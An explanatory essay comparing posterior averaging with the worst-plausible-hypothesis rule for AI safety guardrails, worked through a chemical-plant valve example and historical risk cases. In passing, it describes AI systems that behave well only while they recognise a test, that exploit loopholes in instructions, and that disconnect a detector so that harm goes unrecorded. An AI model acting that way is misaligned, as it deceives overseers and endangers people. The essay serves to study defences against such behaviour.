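# Posterior averaging and the worst plausible hypothesis as ways of estimating the probability of harm

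## Estimating harm when several hypotheses fit the data

The probability that an action causes harm often depends on uncertain facts. A drug may be safe except in people with a rare gene, and a bridge may hold a heavy lorry unless a weld inside it has cracked. When several hypotheses fit the evidence but imply different probabilities of harm, a rule is needed to get a single estimate. Posterior averaging takes the mean of these probabilities, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis given the evidence. The worst-case rule takes the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that remains plausible, regardless of how many other plausible hypotheses imply a lower one.

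The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed the worst-case rule as a safeguard for AI systems in his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved theorems about the rule and compared it with averaging in a simulation. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in July 2025.

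### From prior to posterior

A hypothesis is a complete candidate account of how the data arise, and it also assigns a probability of harm to each action. Some papers call it a "theory" or "world model". The true hypothesis is the one that generates the data, and nobody knows which one it is.

More data does not always narrow the hypotheses to one. Bengio cites a result from the theory of causality showing that even infinitely many passive observations can fit several causal models equally well. If two alarms always sound together, nobody can tell from past soundings whether the first sets off the second or the reverse. To find out, somebody has to trigger one and watch the other.

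In an invented example, the control software of a chemical plant can open either of two valves. Action A opens a valve that a contractor has just repaired. Action B opens an old valve whose behavior is well known. The harm is a leak of toxic gas. Under hypotheses h₁, h₂ and h₃, the repair is sound, and they differ only in how rarely a sound valve leaks. Under h₄, the repair has failed.

The prior weight of a hypothesis is its probability before anyone looks at the data. The engineers at the plant have no reason to favour any of the four, so each gets 0.25. Priors need not be equal, and Bengio suggests giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, with a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the length of the hypothesis in bits when written in a chosen language. Ten extra bits then make a hypothesis's prior weight 1,024 times smaller.

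Then come the data, in this case a set of pressure readings. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of exactly these readings if that hypothesis is true. Suppose it is 0.24 under h₁, 0.10 under h₂, 0.048 under h₃ and 0.012 under h₄: a failed repair would make the readings unusual, though not impossible. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior weight, the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in. With D for the data,

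P(hᵢ | D) = P(hᵢ) × P(D | hᵢ) ÷ [the sum of P(hⱼ) × P(D | hⱼ) over all hypotheses hⱼ].

The products of prior and likelihood for the four hypotheses are 0.060, 0.025, 0.012 and 0.003. Dividing each by their sum, 0.100, gives posterior weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.03.

The calculation follows a norm called conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states that a rational person who learns some piece of evidence, and nothing else, should replace the old probability of any claim with its old probability conditional on that evidence. Because the rule multiplies each prior by a likelihood, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the readings are. The rule then divides by the total, so each posterior weight is relative to the other hypotheses on the list. h₁ fits the readings twenty times as well as h₄ does, but its weight of 0.60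 does not mean that it fits them well in absolute terms. If the engineers had left the best explanation off the list, the weights would still add up to one.

### Chance within a hypothesis, ignorance between hypotheses

Bengio and colleagues treat harm as an event that either happens or does not. In the simplest setting they consider, each hypothesis gives a probability of harm for an action. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability of reaching each possible resulting state by the probability that the state counts as harmful, then adds up the products. Hypotheses can therefore differ on both where an action leads and what counts as harm. A safety instruction in ordinary language may have several readings, and the posterior can spread its weight over them as it does over physical facts.

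The final figure combines two kinds of uncertainty. Under h₁ the repaired valve leaks once in a thousand openings. That number describes chance, because even an engineer who was certain of h₁ could not tell whether the next opening would leak. The posterior weight of h₄ describes ignorance. The repair has either failed or held, and 0.03 is the probability, given the evidence, that it failed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains that statisticians call chance "aleatoric" uncertainty, from the Latin for dice, and ignorance "epistemic" uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge.

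Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but the same paper notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face with better than even odds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model, which tracks more hidden variables, can sometimes explain what another model treats as irreducible noise. If the engineers at the plant added temperature and wear to their hypotheses, they could investigate part of the "once in a thousand" chance.

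*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects the common definition of ignorance as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. It gives a case in which the training data carry no information about an unknown quantity at any sample size, but one observation from elsewhere settles it. The same could happen with the valve. If the only gauge sat upstream, where a sound repair and a failed one produce identical readings, a million further readings would leave the weight of h₄ unchanged, but a single look at the seal would move it to zero or one. A rule that estimates harm can therefore rely on the posterior to sort out the hypotheses over time only if the incoming data bear on the point where they disagree.

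### The two rules and the guardrail

Write wᵢ for the posterior weight of hypothesis hᵢ, and pᵢ(a) for the harm probability of action a under it. The averaging rule estimates harm by the weighted mean:

average(a) = w₁ × p₁(a) + w₂ × p₂(a) + … , over all hypotheses.

This quantity is usually called the posterior predictive probability. It can be computed by hand for four hypotheses, but a system that reasons about the world at large would have too many hypotheses to list. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a research plan for AI systems without goals of their own, therefore proposes training a neural network to approximate the average directly.

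The worst-case rule needs one more ingredient, the plausibility threshold α. A hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below α drops out, and the hypotheses that pass form the plausible set. The estimate is the highest harm probability in that set:

worst(a) = the largest pᵢ(a) among hypotheses with wᵢ ≥ α.

Posterior averaging multiplies the probability of harm under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, so a hypothesis with a small weight has little effect on the result. The worst-case method uses the weights only to decide which hypotheses to include, so one that barely qualifies can determine the estimate on its own.

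To define their plausible set, Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Since that combined weight never exceeds one, their set contains every hypothesis with a weight of at least α, and sometimes a few more.

Either estimate can be used in a guardrail, which checks a system's proposed actions before they are carried out. The guardrail estimates the harm probability of each proposed action and refuses the action if the estimate is above a harm tolerance C. With the worst-case rule, it refuses an action whenever at least one plausible hypothesis gives a harm probability above C. In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the check runs before every step. The system chooses among the actions that remain, and the run ends if there are none. Outside a simulation,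 the system might instead hand over to a simpler and more restricted one.

The case for checking each action as it comes up is that tests before release may miss the circumstances that matter, and an AI system that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Bengio calls such tests spot checks in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

Work on such guardrails has not settled on one of the two rules. Under the 2025 research plan, a guardrail would block an action if its estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This combines an estimate of the overall risk with something close to the worst-case rule. The more recent design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses averaging and has no step that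 searches for the most alarming hypothesis. It trains a predictor to match the posterior and withholds an output if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by at least a set amount, compared with releasing nothing.

### Two actions under both rules

The figures for the two valves are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior weight | Harm probability of A | Harm probability of B |
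|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ (repair sound) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| h₂ (repair sound) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| h₃ (repair sound) | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| h₄ (repair failed) | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Let the harm tolerance C be 0.05 and the plausibility threshold α be 0.01. The failure probability δ = 0.05 is used only in the guarantee for the worst-case rule, not in either estimate. The guarantee fails with probability at most δ, and it requires α to be less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis. That product is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so α = 0.01 is small enough.

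For action A the averaging rule gives

0.60 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.12 × 0.005 + 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.0006 + 0.0005 + 0.0006 + 0.0270 = 0.0287.

The failed-repair hypothesis, h₄, contributes 0.0270 of the average, about 94 percent of the total, although it holds only 3 percent of the weight. The average is still about thirty times lower than the 0.90 probability of harm if h₄ is true, because of dilution by the three benign hypotheses, which hold the other 97 percent of the weight.

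Under the worst-case rule, all four hypotheses count as plausible, since even the one with the lowest weight has three times the minimum set by α. The more inclusive plausible set of Bengio and colleagues contains the same four. The estimate for A is the highest harm probability among them, 0.90.

Both rules give action B a 0.04 probability of harm, because all four hypotheses assign it that figure. B's risk is entirely due to chance, so inspecting the repaired valve would leave it at 0.04. A's risk comes mostly from not knowing which hypothesis is true, and the same inspection would either raise it to 0.90 or lower it to 0.005 or less.

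When the tolerance C is 0.05, a guardrail that averages over the hypotheses allows both actions, since the average risk is 0.0287 for A and 0.04 for B. A guardrail that uses the worst plausible hypothesis allows B but blocks A, even though A has the lower average risk.

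## The case for averaging over all hypotheses

### The average as the probability of harm

Anyone who accepts the posterior weights in the valve example already believes that opening the repaired valve has a 0.0287 probability of causing a leak. Exactly one of the four hypotheses is true, so the probability of a leak is found by multiplying each hypothesis's weight by its harm probability and adding the results. A probability of 0.90 is right only for someone certain that the repair failed. Supporters of the worst-case rule offer 0.90 as a cautious upper limit, but an upper limit is not an estimate of how likely a leak is.

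Grouping the hypotheses differently does not change the average. Merging h₁, h₂ and h₃ into a single hypothesis, "the repair is sound", gives it a weight of 0.97 and a harm probability of about 0.00175, and the average is still 0.0287. Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, prove more generally that averaging over separate models gives exactly the same answer as treating them as one model with a mixed prior. Their example is a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. One model assumes the coin is fair, and the other treats every possible bias as equally likely. If the two start with equal weights, their weights after the tosses are 0.523 and 0.477. The chance of heads is 0.500 under the first model and 0.598 under the second, so the average is 0.547.

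Other statisticians had reported contradictions between tests and estimates made from the same data. Campbell and Gustafson say these arise when people give equal weight to the fair-coin model and the model that allows bias while testing whether a coin is fair, but then treat the second model as certain while estimating the bias. A guardrail that weighs hypotheses by the evidence but ignores those weights when estimating harm can be criticized for a similar inconsistency.

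The average is also calibrated, in the sense that harm follows a 3 percent estimate about 3 percent of the time. Suppose there are 100,000 chemical plants and, matching the prior, each of the four hypotheses is true at 25,000 of them. The pressure readings from the example appear at 6,000 of the h₁ plants, 2,500 of the h₂ plants, 1,200 of the h₃ plants and 300 of the h₄ plants, for a total of 10,000. If operators at all 10,000 open the repaired valve, they should expect 6 + 5 + 6 + 270 = 287 leaks, or 2.87 percent, which equals the posterior average. The two also match for any other readings, because the posterior weight of a hypothesis is its share of the plants that produce those readings. *Bayesian Classification and Regression with High Dimensional Features* (2007) contains a general proof for predictive probabilities, which averages over both the data and the parameters drawn from the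 prior.

Statisticians use this property to test their software. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that draws a true value from the prior, generates data from it, computes the posterior and records where the true value falls. Over many repetitions, a 90 percent interval should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. When Cai and colleagues deliberately made a posterior three times too narrow, the test exposed the error, and they calculated a correction factor of 3.08 from the simulations. A popular fast approximation failed the same test on a standard textbook problem, while a slower sampling method passed. A guardrail for a complex world would have to use an approximation, so it would not automatically be calibrated, but its builders could run such simulations before relying on it.

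Calibration holds over worlds drawn from the prior, and the real world may not resemble them. Suppose this contractor's repairs fail half the time, and the three sound-repair hypotheses share the other half equally. About 7.8 percent of plants with the same readings would have a leak, so the engineers' estimate of 2.87 percent would be far too low. More generally, *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) states that Bayesian posteriors have guaranteed calibration only if the model is well specified, meaning that it can describe the process that generates the data.

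Even with the right prior, calibration does little to help the 300 plants where the repair failed, 270 of which have a leak. But their operators see the same readings as the other operators in the group of 10,000, so no estimate based on those readings could single them out. The estimate for the group also cannot fall below the 0.027 that h₄ contributes, so the valve would still stay shut if the tolerance were low enough.

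### Putting the stakes in the tolerance

The choice of tolerance is where the severity of harm comes in. Let K be the cost of the harm and R the cost of refusing the action, such as a delay or lost production. Allowing an action with harm probability p costs p × K on average, and refusing it costs R. Allowing is cheaper when p × K < R, which is the same as p < R ÷ K. The harm tolerance is therefore

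C = R ÷ K.

The tolerance of 0.05 in the valve example means that a leak is twenty times as costly as a refusal. If a refusal costs $1 million and a leak $20 million, the expected cost is $574,000 for opening A and $800,000 for opening B. Both are better than refusing, and A is better than B. A guardrail that blocks A and allows B loses $226,000 on average each time the situation comes up. If the plant stood next to a town and a leak would cost $1 billion, the tolerance would fall to 0.001, and a guardrail using the average would refuse both valves even though the probabilities were the same.

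On this view, somebody who raises the estimate for A to 0.90 because a leak would be terrible, and also sets a low tolerance for the same reason, counts the severity twice. Keeping probability and severity separate also lets engineers check the probability against the record of past leaks, while the people who answer for the plant decide how bad a leak or a refusal would be. Statistical testing works similarly. Campbell and Gustafson note that the strength of evidence people require before they accept a model depends on the prior odds and on how serious each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

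The same calculation gives very low tolerances for catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply it to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They count only the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, the probability of disaster would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 6.5 million. They also point out that some risk-averse people consider a small chance of a disaster worse than its expected loss. Nobody in that dispute considers it better, so the formula gives the loosest tolerance that either side could accept. Engineers who design for earthquakes have a related disagreement about whether to use the mean of competing hazard models or a high percentile.

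Lowering the tolerance as the stakes rise invites an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter, anyone can block any action by alleging a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a bigger potential disaster should lower the probability needed to stop an action, replies that the objection has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim there are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues give a more general reply, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which this could destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that the world would end because someone did *not* drop it, and the two expected losses cancel. This reply works when the alleged danger has no mechanism behind it. If there is a faint but real mechanism, the calculation does favor refusing, and defenders of expected loss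 have to accept that.

### A remedy for overconfidence

A more common alternative to averaging than worst-case reasoning is to pick the hypothesis that fits best and ignore the rest. Averaging is usually more cautious than this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates the difference with two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training rewards a neural network for explaining the data, and the network can earn the full reward by putting all its belief in either explanation. If it settles on the explanation that predicts no harm, it will judge the action safe. If the explanations put the probability of harm at 0 and 0.9, the network's estimate could be either figure, depending on the accidents of training, while the average is 0.45.

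In the valve example, the best-fitting hypothesis is h₁, which gives A a harm probability of 0.001. The average is almost 29 times as high. The gap matters more when a system searches for good plans, because the search tends to find plans that the model wrongly rates as good. The same research plan calls these "false treasures". It also argues that a system that averages over the possible readings of a safety rule does not rely entirely on one that contains a loophole.

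Ord and colleagues show that averaging can raise an estimate even when the dangerous hypothesis has very little weight. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. This makes the total probability of catastrophe about a thousand times the report's figure.

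Putting the chance of a flawed argument at one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved an error of model. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out the decay of one of the particles involved.

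Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis, whose argument had about 30 steps, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times that bound.

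The safety case did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier figure. The episode supports the claim that expert safety arguments contain errors that other experts miss, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a correct conclusion.

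The weak point of the calculation is therefore the probability of catastrophe given a flaw. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues grant that the safety argument might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be bold to assume this without an argument, and they admit that nobody has much idea what the number is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a billion chance of disaster, averaging would give 10⁻¹⁸, 22 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

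Researchers can lower the total by adding independent arguments, so that a second one still holds if the first fails. The black-hole analysis that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings did this with three arguments in sequence. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own method. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that it was wrong and that people should accept the report's figure of one in a billion, the average would be about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

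In this example, averaging is more cautious than the worst-case rule. The hypothesis that the argument is flawed has a weight of 0.001, so a plausibility threshold of 0.01 excludes it. The worst-case estimate is then the report's own figure of one in a billion, while the average is one in a million. Averaging has no cut-off, so a hypothesis with a very small weight can still add to the estimate if it is dangerous enough.

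### What averaging did in two real forecasts

The collider numbers are illustrations, but Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, worked with actual data, and the results are more mixed. Draper criticized the habit of searching the data for one best model and then proceeding as if it were known to be true. J. L. Adams showed how much false confidence this can produce by running 114 model-building strategies on simulated data in which the outcome was unrelated to any of the variables used to predict it. A valid analysis would have given an average significance level of 0.5. Every strategy that selected variables automatically gave an average below 0.01, which most researchers would read as strong evidence of a relationship.

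One of Draper's two cases was the price of oil. In 1980 a group of 43 economists and energy experts ran ten models under twelve scenarios. Most attention went to a single "reference" scenario, which implied a 1986 price of about $39 a barrel, with a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all the scenarios and models and allowed for errors in the forecasts. The mean rose to $46, further from the truth, but the range became much wider, with about a 1 percent chance of a price below $14. A bell curve fitted to the reference scenario's range would have put that chance at about 0.03 percent. Averaging would therefore have shown a company that stood to lose from a price collapse a risk about thirty times higher, though still small.

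The other case was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded shortly after take-off on January 28, 1986, because a joint on one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and the night before the launch, engineers and managers discussed whether cold would make the rings fail. The forecast was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had taken off below 53°F. In 1989 S. R. Dalal and colleagues fitted a single model to the data from those flights and put the probability of erosion in a joint's main O-ring at 0.88 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1. Draper gave six models equal prior weight and computed their posteriors from the same flights.

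| Model of O-ring erosion | Posterior weight | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 0.282 | 0.97 |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 0.286 | 0.90 |
| Temperature, probit curve | 0.300 | 0.85 |
| Temperature and test pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 |
| Temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.54 |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The average was 0.88, the same as the single model's estimate, but the 90 percent interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. Five of the models gave almost the same predictions over the temperatures at which shuttles had flown and differed only at colder temperatures. The wider interval doesn't change the chance of erosion in a single joint, which depends only on the average.

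Averaging raised the estimate most in comparison with the model in the last row, which some of the people involved in the launch decision favoured. That model put the risk of erosion at about 5 percent. The average is more than 17 times higher, mainly because the data cut that model's weight from one in six to 0.005. The worst-case rule would have given a similar estimate, 0.97. So in the Challenger case, having several models on the list mattered much more than the method of combining them.

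Draper acknowledged that averaging cannot account for possibilities nobody has thought of. One could reserve some probability for an "other" category, but Draper saw no way to settle how much to reserve or what that category should predict.

### A guardrail built on the average

Yoshua Bengio and Michael Cohen, two of the researchers behind the worst-case proposal, also worked on the 2026 guardrail that uses averaging. Its predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and the probability if it withholds the answer. Both estimates treat the release as an intervention, so they concern what releasing the answer would cause.

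Bengio and colleagues convert both probabilities to log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The guardrail withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ m,

where m is a margin that the designers choose. Since a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, m sets how many times the odds of harm may rise. A margin of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold rise.

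The same test works for an action such as opening a valve. Suppose the plant has a 0.001 chance of a leak even if both valves stay shut, so the background odds are 0.001 ÷ 0.999 = 0.001001. Action A raises the odds to 0.0287 ÷ 0.9713 = 0.02955, which is about 29.5 times the background odds and an increase of 3.38 in log-odds. Action B raises the odds about 41.6-fold, an increase of 3.73 in log-odds. With a margin of 2.3, the guardrail blocks both actions, although both passed the fixed tolerance of 0.05. The margin m would have to be about 3.96 to match that tolerance at this background risk. At a margin of 3.5, the guardrail would allow A and block B, the reverse of what the worst-case rule does.

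Expected-loss reasoning leads to a somewhat different test. If harm is possible even after a refusal, it allows an action when the *increase* in the probability of harm is below R ÷ K, whereas the log-odds test limits the ratio by which the odds of harm rise. With a margin m of 2.3, an action that raises the probability of harm from 0.30 to 0.80 passes because the odds rise only 9.3-fold, but one that raises it from one in a billion to one in ten million fails because the odds rise a hundredfold. Using a ratio makes the check sensitive to rare harms, which is useful when the harm is a catastrophe, but a designer who wants to minimize expected loss would have to adjust m to the background risk.

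The comparison also depends on what happens when the system withholds an answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and say that cases where it is itself risky need a separate analysis. If pressure builds up dangerously while both valves stay shut, the background risk is high, and opening a valve looks better by comparison. Limiting the risk of each release also does not limit their combined effect. Two releases that each multiply the odds of harm by 9 would both pass at a margin of 2.3, but together could multiply the odds by 81. Bengio and colleagues assume separately that the guarded system stays within its overall risk limit when the predictor matches the posterior exactly.

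They also measure safety relative to the posterior, not the facts. Whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards is, they say, "not settled by our theorems". If the engineers had left the failed repair off their list, the average for action A would have been about 0.00175. The odds of a leak would have appeared to rise by only 75 percent, and the guardrail would have let the engineers open the valve.

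## The case for the worst plausible hypothesis

Across the 10,000 plants with the same pressure readings, the posterior average gives the right number of leaks, but it is far too low at the 300 where the repair has failed. Supporters of the worst-case rule are concerned with those 300. They accept an estimate that is much too high at the other 9,700 so that it is unlikely to be too low, whichever hypothesis is true.

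### A committee with one correct member

Bengio and colleagues introduce the rule by imagining a committee of wise people. The members have different theories of the world that fit the available data equally well, but exactly one theory is correct, and nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities gives every member an equal vote, so the committee can approve a harmful action if the member with the correct theory is in the minority.

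Suppose nineteen members of a twenty-member committee put the probability of harm at 0.001 and one puts it at 0.90. The average is 0.046, so with a tolerance of 0.05 the committee goes ahead. If it listened only to its most worried member, it would use 0.90, which cannot be lower than the correct member's figure because the correct member is one of the twenty. This holds however large the majority is. A hundred more members who see no danger would lower the average to about 0.0085 and leave the maximum at 0.90.

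The average of 0.046 already takes into account that the member that predicts a high probability of harm has only one chance in twenty of being right. Bengio and colleagues do not dispute this, but they want a guarantee that the true probability of harm is below the tolerance. An average cannot give one, even if the system makes no errors of calculation. In *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the abstract of a seminar talk, Bengio asks what could go wrong with a perfect posterior and gives the example of a true theory that is in the minority about harm.

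Hypotheses are not equally plausible, and a rule that always used the one assigning the highest probability to harm would let any far-fetched hypothesis block an action. The plausibility threshold prevents this by excluding hypotheses with too little posterior weight.

### A thought that makes a person hesitate

Bengio's February 2024 essay compares the rule to an everyday experience. When people think of a possibility that is consistent with everything they know and would be catastrophic if true, they become cautious and sometimes take a safer path, even if it is slower or pays less. For example, a driver about to reverse out of a garage may remember that a child was playing in the yard earlier, and get out to look even without thinking it likely that the child is behind the car.

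The essay turns this into an argument about a system that keeps track of every plausible hypothesis. The true hypothesis is among them, so if it predicts major harm from an action, at least one plausible hypothesis does. So if no plausible hypothesis predicts major harm, the system can conclude that the action is safe without finding out which hypothesis is true.

The method has to search for the worst plausible hypothesis, since it could not list every hypothesis about the world. Bengio proposes assuming that the action has led to harm and sampling the hypotheses that would best account for it. In the valve example, h₄, the failed repair, has only 3 percent of the ordinary posterior weight, but 94 percent once a leak from the repaired valve is assumed. Finding h₄ would take about 33 random draws on average from the ordinary posterior, but usually only one if the leak is assumed.

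A search that finds no dangerous plausible hypothesis is reassuring only if the search is good. Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that none exists, which is the approach of his collaborator David Dalrymple. Overlooking a plausible hypothesis is worse than wrongly treating a far-fetched one as plausible, because the first mistake may lead the system to approve a disastrous action, while the second makes it refuse some safe ones.

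The essay's test differs slightly from the later one in that it rejects an action if the product of posterior weight and harm probability is high enough for some hypothesis. For h₄ and the repaired valve, the product is 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027, so a cut-off of 0.05 would miss the failed repair. The worst-case rule catches it because it checks the two numbers separately.

### An instruction with several readings

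Hypotheses can also differ about what people meant. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold. A wish that could not go wrong in this way would have to rule out an exponentially large number of bad outcomes, so any safety instruction that people can write will have more than one reading.

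The plan's guardrail therefore first works out the plausible readings of the instruction. It then estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the plant's instructions forbid venting hot steam while anyone is in the yard, and a worker is standing in the car park, just outside the fence. The system gives a weight of 0.96 to the reading on which "the yard" means the fenced area and 0.04 to the reading on which it includes the car park. The physical facts are certain, so venting violates the second reading with probability 1 and the first with probability 0. The average is 0.04, so a guardrail that averages will allow the venting at a tolerance of 0.05, while a worst-case guardrail will refuse. More pressure readings would not settle what "the yard" means, but a phone call to the person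 who wrote the instruction would, so little is lost by refusing here.

The argument is stronger when a capable agent is choosing the actions. The research plan compares such an agent to a company that uses a large team of lawyers to find legal ways to avoid tax. An agent that pursues a goal under a restriction will tend to find actions that satisfy the letter of the restriction, and the readings disagree about those actions. With averaging and a tolerance of 0.05, the agent can violate any reading whose weight is below 0.05, whereas under the worst-case rule it must find an action that is acceptable on every plausible reading.

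### Harm that occurs and harm on the record

In the fourth example, Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses that agree about everything except the meaning of harm. Under one, harm means that harm has occurred, and under the other, that somebody or something has *recorded* it as having occurred. As long as the recording works, both give the same probability to every observation, so more data of the usual kind cannot help distinguish them, and the ratio of their posterior weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors.

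At the chemical plant, the record might come from a gas detector. Suppose that "a leak occurred" takes five more bits to describe than "the detector recorded a leak". The prior that favours simpler hypotheses then gives the first a weight of about 0.03 and the second about 0.97. Years of accurate records would not change these weights.

Now the control software proposes to disconnect the detector and open a valve that will leak with probability 0.90. The harm probability is 0.90 under the first hypothesis and zero under the second, because a disconnected detector records nothing. The posterior average is about 0.027, below the tolerance of 0.05, while the worst-case estimate is 0.90.

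If the plan went ahead, the record would show no leak. The first hypothesis gives that record a probability of 0.10, and the second gives it 1. Bayes' rule would cut the weight of the first hypothesis from 0.03 to about 0.003, below the plausibility threshold of 0.01. The plant would have leaked, but the first hypothesis, which was correct about the harm, would be excluded from the plausible set because of the evidence.

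The worst-case rule can therefore protect the record only while it is intact. Bengio and colleagues point out that as α approaches zero, the probability that both hypotheses stay plausible until the recording first fails approaches one. If the true hypothesis counts tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can then refuse the first attempt to tamper, and every later attempt as long as none has succeeded.

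### Why the true hypothesis probably stays in the set

The committee was certain to include the correct member, but a plausibility threshold can exclude the true hypothesis if bad luck in the data lowers its weight. For example, a plant with a failed repair may produce a run of normal pressure readings. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how often the true hypothesis is excluded in this way.

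The proof does not require the observations to be independent. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the whole sequence, so later observations may depend on earlier ones and on what the system did. This matters for a guardrail because its own decisions affect which observations it gets. For example, engineers who never open the repaired valve will not learn how it behaves. The proof does require that the hypotheses can be put in a numbered list and that the true one is on the list with a prior above zero.

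The first step concerns the *inverse* of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which is large when the weight is small. Let w be the current weight. Let P(z) be the probability of the next observation z under the true hypothesis, and M(z) its probability averaged over all the hypotheses with their current weights. By Bayes' rule,

new weight = w × P(z) ÷ M(z), and so 1 ÷ new weight = M(z) ÷ (w × P(z)).

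The expected value of this inverse is the sum, over every possible z, of the inverse times P(z), the probability that z really occurs. P(z) cancels, leaving the sum of all the M(z), divided by w. The M(z) are probabilities that add up to one, so the result is 1 ÷ w, the same as before the observation. If some observations are impossible under the true hypothesis, the sum leaves them out and the result can be lower. In either case, the inverse weight does not rise on average.

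A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose the repair has failed, so h₄ is true, and its weight is still the prior of 0.25, whose inverse is 4. A test of the valve sets off an alarm with probability 0.5 under h₄ and 0.1 under the other three hypotheses. The average probability of an alarm is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. If there is an alarm, the weight of h₄ becomes 0.125 ÷ 0.2 = 0.625, and the inverse is 1.6. If there is no alarm, the weight becomes 0.125 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.156, and the inverse is 6.4. Since h₄ is true, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the expected inverse is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 4, the same as before the test.

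The second step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a quantity is never negative and does not rise on average, the chance that it *ever* reaches some high level is at most its starting value divided by that level. Bengio and colleagues explain it with a share that costs 4 and whose price does not rise on average. If the price had a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 80, an investor who bought the share and planned to sell at 80 would get back at least 8 on average for an outlay of 4, which contradicts the assumption. The chance can be at most 4 ÷ 80, or 5 percent.

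An inverse weight of 80 is a weight of 0.0125, which is 0.05 × 0.25. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

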